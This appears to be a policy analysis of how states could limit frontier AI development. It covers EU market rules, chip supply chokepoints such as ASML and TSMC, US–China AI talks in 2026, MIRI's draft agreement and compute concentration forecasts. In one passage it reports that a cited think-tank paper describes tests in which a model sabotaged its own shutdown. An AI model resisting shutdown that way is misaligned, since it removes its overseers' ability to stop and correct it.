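States without a chip industry can still decide what companies may sell to their residents. The European Union has about 450 million people, and its AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data. Those that train a model with more than 10^25 operations must normally also assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year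 later, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

The leading American companies have mostly chosen to stay in the European market and cooperate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the voluntary code of practice for complying with the EU AI Act. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The signatories already did many of the things in the code in some form, so their agreement is weak evidence that they would accept a limit on training.

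Italy's dispute with OpenAI is a small test of what a state can gain by restricting access to its market. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later with clearer privacy information and an age check. A single middle power had obtained changes from a leading laboratory, but they were easy for it to make. In 2024 Meta chose to withhold a product instead, excluding companies based in the European Union from the licence for its Llama models that process images.

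A rule tied to sales also covers only what a company sells. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, as well as systems used only for defence or national security. A laboratory could train a more dangerous model in Texas and use it for its own research without offering it to a European customer. Members of a treaty could close this gap by refusing to buy anything from a company that trained such a model anywhere. European governments would then have to justify cutting off tools that their hospitals and businesses used every day.

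China has different weak points. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that China can profit from the AI industry beyond models only if it has access to global markets. Closing those markets to Chinese devices and networks could therefore hurt it. But an import ban would do little about China's open-weight models, which anyone can download without buying a service. Rhodium Group also has a different coalition in mind, which includes the United States and excludes China.

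The European Union has become more cautious about its own AI rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses, such as software that selects job applicants, by up to 16 months. Governments that hesitate over the cost of regulating hiring software seem unlikely to close their markets to the most popular AI products.

### How quickly a cut-off would work

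Chips already in data centres keep working after their supplier stops selling, so a cut-off would leave the United States with all its current compute and affect only what it could add.

A complete cut-off could still greatly reduce growth in compute. Suppose the world's stock of AI compute doubled every year, which would be slower than its recent growth. A cut-off would leave American companies with half the compute they would otherwise have after one year, and a quarter after two. If superintelligence needs ten times today's compute, they would have to wait for new factories instead of reaching that level in a little over three years. If today's chips are enough, the cut-off would come too late. Better training methods would also let laboratories do more with the chips they had.

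How soon an embargo would take effect depends on which supplier stops. A chip takes several months to make, so an embargo by TSMC or the memory companies would reduce deliveries within a year. An embargo on new ASML machines would take longer, because the machines last for years and factories that already have them could continue to make chips. ASML could have a faster effect by refusing to maintain and repair its machines, though this would stop production in Taiwan and South Korea as well as in the United States.

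Using a chokepoint also encourages others to replace it. Liu recounts that when Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea responded by building up its own suppliers. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has argued that limits on sales to China would only make Chinese competitors develop their tools faster. ASML has a commercial interest in saying so, but the South Korean case supports the point. A coalition might therefore be able to use its strongest chokepoint only once.

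### American power over the suppliers

The United States claims the right to control many chipmaking machines built in other countries. Its Foreign Direct Product Rule covers foreign goods that use American software, technology or components. Machines from ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron all rely on some American technology, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. If the companies ignored the rule, the United States could cut them off from that technology, fine them or seize their assets.

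A bill introduced in Congress in April 2026 would use this power more aggressively. The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) calls export controls on chipmaking equipment one of the most effective American defences in this field. It would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced tools in China. If they failed to show progress, the Commerce Department would have to impose the controls itself, according to the office of Senator Ricketts, who is one of the bill's sponsors (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026). Five Chinese companies, including SMIC, Huawei and CXMT, would lose foreign equipment, servicing and technical support at all their facilities.

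In July, lawmakers moved to add the MATCH Act and two other measures to the annual defence bill. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, called this a new escalation in the rivalry. In November, the Dutch foreign ministry told Politico that such measures were "unacceptable between partners". *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 2026) reports that by early December the bill looked likely to change or slip into 2027 because Senator Ruben Gallego thought it too broad. The Dutch trade minister was travelling to Washington to oppose the bill.

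This dispute is good evidence that American allies do not simply obey. But the Netherlands was resisting so that ASML could keep selling to China, and under a treaty it would have to restrict ASML's sales instead. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), the bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. In 2025 China provided 27 per cent of ASML's revenue and the United States roughly 16, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*. An embargo on both would threaten more than 40 per cent of its revenue, not counting the machines it sells to Taiwanese and South Korean factories that serve American customers.

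American law could not force ASML to sell to an American factory, but it could make refusing very expensive, because ASML makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego. The AI Futures Project places TSMC within the American sphere of influence because its equipment comes from the United States and allied countries. CSIS points out that the Netherlands and Japan would also need new legislation before a joint arrangement on lithography could work. That would give the United States plenty of time to object.

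Taiwan and South Korea have a more basic reason to avoid a confrontation. They rely on the United States for their defence, as they did when American pressure ended their nuclear weapons work. To use chips as leverage, Taiwan would have to withhold its most valuable product from the country it expects to help it against a Chinese attack. Bloomberg Economics, as reported by Insurance Journal (2026), estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in the first year. A Taiwanese government would accept almost any American demand about chips rather than risk such a war.

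### Retaliation against individual members

A superpower would probably respond to an embargo by pressuring its members one at a time. The chip company Nexperia shows how this can work. In September 2025, partly because of American pressure, the Dutch government took control of the company from its Chinese owner. China retaliated against Nexperia, whose chips are simple but widely used in cars, and the resulting shortages shut down Honda factories in Mexico. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

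China may gain more power over chip supply. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chained to China* (2025) warns that a coming surge in Chinese production of older chips could drive out other producers and leave the world heavily dependent on China. Mark Carney told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that middle powers could "compete with each other for favor" or combine, according to the Taipei Times (2026). An embargo would give its members more reason to compete for favour, since the first to leave could expect a reward.

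The proposers accept that the first version of their plan did not deal with this problem. They suggest very heavy penalties for leaving the coalition, but put more weight on members' conviction. A government that joined for minor reasons would be easy to bribe or frighten into leaving, while one that believed superintelligence would end its country's independence, even in the best case, would be much harder to sway.

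Critics also argue that American or Chinese leaders who thought superintelligence was two to five years away would accept enormous economic losses to get it first. The proposers largely agree. They expect to need some of the harsher measures, and think broad sanctions could at least slow the superpowers while middle powers prepared military threats. They also want the coalition to form early, before either superpower is confident of success.

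These replies are consistent, but they show how much agreement the plan requires before it starts. Governments would have to be convinced of the danger while it was still a forecast, and then risk war with a nuclear-armed state to prevent it. Finland and Poland left the mine ban treaty rather than continue to give up landmines, which is a much smaller sacrifice.

### Unequal effects on the two leaders

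A cut-off would also hurt China more than the United States. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. Its researchers traced chips through the industries that use them and modelled two cases, a disruption in Taiwan and a separation of the two countries' supply chains.

China could see an embargo that applied equally to both countries as in effect an American policy, because most of the coalition's likely members are American allies and several already restrict exports to China. Chinese leaders would have little reason to believe that the Netherlands and Japan would be as strict with the United States.

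Epoch's estimate covers the whole economy, including cars and electronics, and the balance is different for frontier AI alone. China has already lost legal access to EUV machines and to most of the best AI chips. A new embargo would take away much of what remains, above all foreign memory, without which Epoch expects Huawei to fall even further behind Nvidia. American laboratories still get nearly all the chips they can pay for, so they have more to lose in absolute terms. The coalition would therefore affect frontier AI most by withholding chips from the United States, the country its members are least willing to confront.

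## Does concentration make a US–China agreement easier?

Concentration makes limits on frontier AI easier to negotiate, because only the United States and China would have to accept them at first. But it also makes each government more worried that limits would help its one serious rival. By early December 2026 the two had agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for incidents, but not to limit frontier development.

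### Why a small group can succeed

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often achieve things that large ones don't. Suppose a group would gain V in total from a shared benefit, and one member would receive a fraction F of that gain. That member will pay the whole cost C if F × V > C. If all members gain equally, the total gain must be more than 100 times the cost before anyone in a group of 100 does this, but only more than twice the cost in a group of two.

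Olson added that small groups are easier to organise. The United States and China have one relationship to manage, while the 162 parties to the mine ban treaty form 13,041 pairs. A conference lets those parties bargain together rather than pair by pair, but each still has to be persuaded.

The theory fits AI less well than the compute figures suggest, because F is a member's share of the benefit, and the whole world would benefit from avoiding an AI disaster. The two leaders have 82 per cent of AI compute but a little over 40 per cent of the world's economy and about a fifth of its people. They would therefore bear most of the burden of a halt and receive less than half of the benefit. They might still think a halt worthwhile if they expected a disaster to destroy them too.

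In *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978), the economist Thomas Schelling used k for the smallest number of a group's members who would gain by holding back even if nobody else did. Suppose twenty equal states carry on a harmful activity, each state that stops removes a twentieth of the harm, and stopping hurts a state half as much as the full harm does. If ten states stopped, they would only break even, so k is 11. If two states each carried on half of the activity, k would be 2.

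For AI, k depends on how long the halt has to last. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped, a developer elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years. The two states could therefore gain some time by themselves, but a halt lasting decades would require nearly every state capable of frontier development to take part.

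### Why two rivals may still refuse

Olson and Schelling assumed that members care about their own gains. Rival states also care about each other's. One simple way to show this is to subtract part of the rival's gain from a state's own:

value of the agreement = own gain − r × rival's gain

Here r measures how much a state minds its rival's gains, from 0 for a state that ignores them to 1 for a state that cares only about the difference between its own gains and its rival's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agreement is worth 4 to the United States and 6 to China, because the United States gives up a lead. The United States will sign only if r is below 0.67. If the agreement also removes a shared danger worth 20 to each, the gains become 24 and 26, and the United States will sign at any r below 0.92. The two governments' beliefs about the danger may therefore matter more than their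 bargaining skill.

The political scientist Duncan Snidal showed in 1991 that this problem is worst when there are only two states. With many states, one that rejects a good deal to spite a rival falls behind all the others. The concentration of frontier AI in two states therefore makes bargaining easier but also makes rivalry a bigger obstacle to agreement.

Some people in each country think the other wants AI talks in order to get ahead. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said the United States sought talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and they expected Washington to tighten its controls on Chinese AI. American opponents of an agreement accuse China of wanting rules that would slow the United States.

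The American lead also makes it hard to choose a limit. An equal cap on both countries would erase the lead, while caps proportional to present compute would let the United States keep about seven times as much as China. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 took the second approach with battleships, allowing Japan three tonnes for every five allowed to each of Britain and the United States. Japan accepted this ratio but came to resent it, and in 1934 gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

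### A design led by the two states

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the fullest design for an agreement led by the United States and China. The agreement would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI.

The United States and China would be the first members of its Executive Council. Other states with significant power or particular leverage over AI could join later, and the Netherlands or South Korea might qualify. MIRI's researchers want to keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections.

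MIRI's draft would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is low enough that it would prohibit training DeepSeek-R1 again, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations.

A limit on training operations becomes less effective as training methods improve. The draft cites research finding that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, a run of 10^24 operations would achieve what takes 81 times as many today. The draft would therefore also restrict research into better training methods. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, few enough for governments to check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and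 intelligence.

To enforce the training limits, governments would find existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor how owners use them. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak rate would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations. They could perform 10^22 in about a week, so someone with 16 unmonitored chips could still break the approval rule.

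Finding the chips would be difficult. The gap between Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the chips smuggled into China is larger than the capacity of the biggest AI data centre. The Chinese government could probably find most of these chips if it wanted to, but the United States would need a way to check. MIRI's researchers expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips, so their draft agreement supports separate American and Chinese efforts to verify compliance, including through their intelligence agencies.

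Inspections would do little to stop a government that broke the agreement openly. The draft lets countries keep their AI chips so that people can go on using current models. A state could therefore restart large training runs soon after leaving. Destroying the chips would lengthen the warning time, perhaps to a decade or more, but at a much higher economic cost. MIRI's researchers chose the cheaper option and rely on the other members to respond quickly.

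### How the draft treats holdouts

MIRI's researchers think that a coalition including the United States and China could attract nearly all other states by offering them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. States that stayed out would face export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and possibly sanctions. If one of them still pursued superintelligence, members could take stronger measures to disrupt its work.

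This is a reasonable case for starting without some states, provided they are weak. The two leaders could deny a holdout most of what it needed, especially if the suppliers of chips and chipmaking machines cooperated. But it isn't a case for starting without one of the leaders, because Canada and Japan could not put similar pressure on the United States. The draft also warns that if only cautious countries stop, the others will continue towards superintelligence.

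The draft would also let governments adopt the agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Its writers acknowledge that the political will for the full agreement does not exist, and that the agreement would require the United States to give up its lead, impose costs on industry and risk exposing secrets to inspectors.

### The case that China would not comply

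*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, argues that the United States should reject any such agreement. Dodge and Hochberg say China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat. In their view, American courts and agencies would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They compare the cheating they expect with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and with the Soviet record in arms control.

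Dodge and Hochberg also argue that China would gain from a general slowdown because it is behind in models and chips. This is a strong objection to a limit that China could secretly break. If both sides obeyed, though, China would have to stop too, and the United States would lose its lead but avoid whatever danger the treaty was meant to prevent. Dodge and Hochberg say little about the risk of losing control of AI, although they describe tests in which a model sabotaged its own shutdown and say that such behaviour makes it important to control the spread of AI.

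One objection to verification is that the same model can write a legal brief, plan a phishing campaign and help design a protein, and an inspector could not see which it was doing. This is a convincing objection to a ban on particular uses. MIRI's draft avoids part of the problem by limiting the size of training runs, which need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Inspectors would still have to tell whether a data centre was training a new model or running an old one. The draft says this would initially require continuous physical access to the chips, which neither government has offered.

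China's record on the ozone treaty is some evidence against the claim that it always cheats, since the government closed illegal CFC-11 factories after foreign researchers detected the emissions. An AI treaty would be a harder test, because CFC-11 had little military value and the researchers could detect the emissions without China's permission.

Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to move as fast as possible and deny China access to chips, software and cloud services. They give estimates that the United States and its allies could keep their hold on the chip supply chain for five to ten years. But they describe the current controls as leaky, citing a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. Tighter tracking would help with either an export ban or a US–China agreement. An export ban has the advantage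 that the United States and its allies can impose it without China's consent, but it would not slow American laboratories.

### What the two governments have agreed

The US and China showed in 2026 how easily two governments can bargain. Trump visited Beijing in May, Xi visited Washington in September, and they met again in Shenzhen in November. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) quotes US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent as saying that American and Chinese leaders had never met so often in a single year. After the Beijing visit, a research centre at Shanghai's Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for AI cooperation promising.

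U.S. and Chinese officials held AI talks in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls this the first AI dialogue between the two countries, but Biden administration officials had met Chinese officials in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024. Roytburg also reports that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time of the September talks.

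Expectations for the Washington summit were low. *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum et al., 2026) predicted little agreement. *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (Campbell, 2026) called a sweeping deal to slow AI unlikely but identified an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (Gewirtz and Sheehan, 2026) similarly argued that the two countries were not ready to slow down but had plenty to discuss.

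The summit's results were close to these predictions. The two governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

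The two governments used different names for the subject of their dialogue. According to Berkowitz, the White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese government's statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it "AI" throughout. The difference could cause trouble in a treaty. Most researchers use "superintelligence" for systems that nobody has yet built, so a ban on superintelligence would cover far more if the word meant all AI.

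### What happened in Shenzhen

Accounts of the 19 November meeting in Shenzhen differ more seriously. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to establish minimum guardrails, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into its definition.

Bessent described a more specific result the next day. In *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, he says the leaders agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that chose a single target by itself would break the first rule but might not break the second.

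Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the military agreement. In December, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote that, by China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that China had used the same phrase in its account of the September talks. The phrase may include military decisions, but it does not mention them. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

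Even if Bessent's account is right, the agreement would limit how armies use AI but not its development. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so a rule for all major operations would be a real extension. Both governments have an interest in such a rule, since neither would gain from a war that a machine started by mistake.

The United States continued to protect its lead during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department took steps to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent abroad. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He said the military agreement had nothing to do with this competition. He may be right about the military rule, but a limit on training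 would affect who was ahead.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to use it to bring the two leaders into a wider agreement. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Prime Minister Andy Burnham has presented the country as an honest broker. On 30 November, Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety.

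*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims for the compact. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

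These aims would not necessarily limit how powerful a model a company could train. The second and third are the easiest to turn into rules, and they would fill a gap in the US–China incident channel by defining what developers must report. The first is harder because nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a much more capable system will do what people want, so governments that took it literally might have to stop developers from building such systems.

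The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the compact differs from a treaty that goes ahead without them. But the G20 works by consensus and its declarations do not bind members, so either country could easily weaken the text or ignore it. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek international agreement before it introduces its own dedicated AI law. This could weaken Britain's position, since it would be asking others to accept rules it had not yet imposed on the Google DeepMind researchers in London.

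### What other states could do

Other states could draft the text of a US–China agreement. American and Chinese officials have so far announced a channel without defining what counts as an incident, and Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the Miami summit. States other than the superpowers also improved the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but could not get it to restrict the superpowers' arsenals. Middle powers drafting an AI agreement would probably be unable to get it to restrict the United States and China.

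Finding a meeting place is not the main obstacle to a US–China agreement, since Trump and Xi have met in each other's countries three times this year. Neutral hosts can help when neither rival wants to negotiate on the other's territory. The United States and the Soviet Union held their first talks on limiting strategic weapons in Helsinki and Vienna.

Supplying inspectors could be more useful. American and Chinese laboratories would each fear that the other country's inspectors might steal their methods. Inspectors from Switzerland or Singapore might worry them less. Britain has already offered the AI Security Institute's expertise to other countries. The United States and China would still want their own evidence, as MIRI expects in its draft, so inspectors from third countries would add to American and Chinese intelligence without replacing it.

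The middle powers would have the most influence after the United States and China agreed. If those two states stopped large training runs, developers in France, South Korea or Japan could take the lead within a few years, so the agreement would last only if their governments joined. In return, these governments could ask for access to existing models or a seat on the council, for example. Their influence would be limited because American companies own some of the AI chips outside the United States and China, and the two states could cut off new supplies. But the two states would have a strong reason to offer good terms, since forcing dozens of countries to comply would be slow and expensive.

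## Will frontier AI stay concentrated in two states?

The United States and China will probably still train the best AI models in 2031, and the American lead over China may grow. Older capabilities spread much faster than frontier ones. A middle power may be able to match one of today's best models within a few years, and it can already run a Chinese model that is about three months behind the best publicly available one.

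Treaties take a long time to have their full effect. The Kyoto Protocol took more than seven years to come into force, and Croatia needed nearly 30 years to clear its mines. An AI treaty signed in 2028 would have most of its effect in the 2030s, when it could cover a quite different share of frontier AI than it would today.

### Who will train the best models?

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, projects that the capacity of the world's AI data centres will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031. The United States would then have a little under 70 per cent, China about 15, Europe just over 5 and all other countries about 11. A treaty without the United States and China could cover at most about 16 per cent of compute, slightly less than the 18 per cent outside those two countries now.

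These are shares of electrical power, which overstate China's position because its chips use more power for the same work. Europe 2031 puts China's current share at 11.5 per cent of power but only about 5 per cent of H100-equivalents. If the ratio between those shares held until 2031, China would have about 7 per cent of the world's compute and the United States about 75 per cent. The effective number of holders, N, would be about 1.7, so compute would be slightly more concentrated than it is today.

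A determined European policy could change this. In Europe 2031's more ambitious scenario, Europe's share reaches 15 per cent by 2031, mostly by reducing the American share. That would raise the ceiling on a treaty's coverage to about 26 per cent. But large data centres take years to build, so in the scenario Europe commits itself in 2026.

Outside Europe, companies and governments have announced projects of a gigawatt or more in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. If all of them are built, they will provide almost 24 gigawatts, or about 6 per cent of the 2031 total. Some of the largest foreign sites will serve American companies, according to Epoch AI's data on individual sites.

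| Site | Host country | Owner | User | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | United Arab Emirates | G42 (Emirati) | OpenAI | 2 million, projected for January 2028 |
| Nusajaya | Malaysia | Not listed | Not listed | 490,000, projected for October 2026 |
| Sines | Portugal | Nscale (British) | Microsoft | 470,000, projected for September 2027 |
| Batam | Indonesia | Oracle (American) | Not listed | 84,000 in May 2026 |
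| Hyperion, for comparison | United States | Meta | Meta | 3.7 million, projected for January 2028 |

Stargate UAE would be more than half the size of the largest American site. If the Emirates joined a treaty, they would add a lot to its coverage on paper but probably much less to its effect, because OpenAI could move its biggest training runs to Texas.

Keeping up with the largest sites is also getting more expensive. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) forecasts that leading laboratories will soon have data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each. The 30 billion euros that the European Union hopes to raise for all its AI gigafactories might pay for one or two of these.

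This growth will probably slow. Europe 2031 forecasts that the yearly growth of the world's AI compute will fall from 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because ASML can build only so many lithography machines. Laboratories' compute can grow faster than the world total for a while if they take a larger share. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) argues that OpenAI and Anthropic may do this over the next few years, but that further growth would then require an economic transformation. Other countries might find it easier to catch up after that.

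### Could China fall further behind?

Huawei, China's main chip designer, is falling further behind Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. That figure could fall to about 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory.

Memory is now the main constraint on China's AI chips. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign memory stacks before American restrictions took effect, and Epoch expects Huawei to use up its remaining share this year. Of the 1.5 million AI chips Huawei will make in 2026, only about 240,000 will have Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Chinese memory production is growing quickly, and as it grows, Huawei's weak processors will become the bigger constraint. SMIC, which manufactures them, can't buy the best lithography machines, so TSMC should be able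 to fit about twice as many transistors into the same area until at least 2030.

The 1 per cent figure leaves out smuggled memory. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as its Chinese suppliers could provide in 2028, which Epoch considers implausible, it would still produce only about 11 per cent as much compute as Nvidia. If Chinese memory production grows very fast, Huawei's output in 2030 might be 12 to 18 per cent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. Measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more for running models than for training them, Huawei's output in 2028 would be about 3 per cent of Nvidia's.

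McGuire reached a similar result in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. Even on generous assumptions about Huawei's factories, the company's output would fall from 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 per cent in 2027. McGuire wants the United States to keep its export controls, and the result supports that position, but Epoch reached nearly the same figures with a different model.

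The gap has sometimes narrowed. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that the best Western chip was about ten times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2018 but only three times as fast in 2025. American policy could also change China's position more quickly than Huawei can. McGuire calculates that three million Nvidia H200s, delivered in 2026, would give China more compute than it could make for itself in any single year before 2028 or 2029. Actual deliveries have been far smaller, partly because Beijing has held back imports.

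Chinese laboratories have so far stayed close to the frontier despite a shortage of chips. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14. If that gap widened, a treaty would depend even more on the United States.

### How soon could a middle power match today's best?

Better methods and data let developers reach the same level of ability with less compute each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by Anson Ho, estimates that the compute required falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range of twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the model that reached each level of ability with the least compute and estimates a yearly fall of between 16-fold and 60-fold,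 depending on how one averages across levels.

Suppose a laboratory trains one of today's best models on 1.1 million H100-equivalents, roughly the capacity of Colossus 2, and a middle power has 11,000 for a run of the same length. At 2025 prices those chips would cost around $340 million. The middle power must wait until the compute required has fallen by a factor of 100. If it falls by a factor of g each year, the wait in years is

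t = log(100) / log(g)

| Yearly fall in compute required | Wait |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years |
| 50-fold | 1.2 years |

Buying more chips would shorten the wait. If the middle power's stock grew as fast as the largest sites have, a tenfold yearly fall would bring the model within reach in about 16 months.

The leaders would also advance in the meantime. At the recent growth rate, the largest site would have eleven times as much compute in two years. With methods a hundred times as efficient, it could do what would take about 1,100 times the compute of Colossus 2 using today's methods. The middle power would have matched the best model of 2026 but would be much further from the best model of 2028.

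The example probably makes catching up look too easy. A developer also needs compute for experiments, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, according to Epoch AI. Some improvements help large runs more than small ones. The Transformer is the design behind most current language models. In one study that Ho describes, it was about 6 times as efficient as an older design in a small experiment and 26 times as efficient in an experiment 30 times larger.

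Developers that are behind can also learn from the leaders' models by training on their answers, a practice often called distillation. Ho thinks this could let a laboratory make up much of a tenfold disadvantage in compute, but probably not all of it. The leaders could make distillation harder by keeping their best models to themselves or selling only to selected customers.

A tenfold yearly fall would also undermine the training limit in MIRI's draft agreement much sooner than the draft assumes. After four years, a permitted run could do 10,000 times as much as today, rather than 81 times. Parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without ratifying a new agreement, and an AI treaty could let its parties lower the training limit in the same way.

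### Running a model that someone else trained

A state with no frontier laboratory can download an open-weight model and run it on its own chips. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far these models trail closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and it was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

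The lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. An average is therefore more informative than the lag on any one day, and Epoch AI put the average at four months for the first part of 2026.

The lag is longer for some dangerous abilities. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber tasks, where the leading open model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months for the previous version, GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months for earlier models. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro across several fields and placed it about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The model did worse in these private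 tests than DeepSeek's own report suggested, so public tests may make Chinese models look closer to the frontier than they are. The best unreleased closed models may also be further ahead.

A few months' delay is short compared with the time it takes to negotiate a treaty. Epoch reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. A criminal in any country could do the same, so every government should prosecute people who misuse such models. But a treaty without China could not stop Moonshot or Z.ai from publishing the next model.

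Running a large model for many people still takes a lot of chips. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes that DeepSeek admitted it had too few chips to serve V4 Pro to most customers. But the number of chips needed for any given level of ability is falling. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before.

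The supply of open models depends on decisions in other countries. According to Epoch, Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed releases, while Baidu moved towards open ones after DeepSeek's success. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the American government considered banning open-weight models this summer and decided against it. Governments and companies can withhold future models, but they can't recall copies people already have.

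### If capability spreads, early rules gain coverage

A treaty among other states would restrain very little today, but it could restrain more as its members became able to build powerful models. The Non-Proliferation Treaty worked this way for dozens of states that might otherwise have built nuclear weapons. Governments also find it easier to give up a project they have not started than one that already has factories, staff and customers. South Korea and Japan are already building up their AI industries, so this advantage may not last long.

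Suppose, for illustration, that five developers in the United States and China reach a dangerous level of ability at the start of 2028, and ten developers elsewhere would reach it two years later. By the end of 2037, the five would have spent 50 developer-years at that level and the ten would have spent 80. A treaty that stopped all ten would prevent 80 of the 130 developer-years, or 62 per cent, though none of those in 2028 and 2029. The treaty would be well worth having if the danger is about the same in every developer-year, but nearly useless if the first two years decide the outcome.

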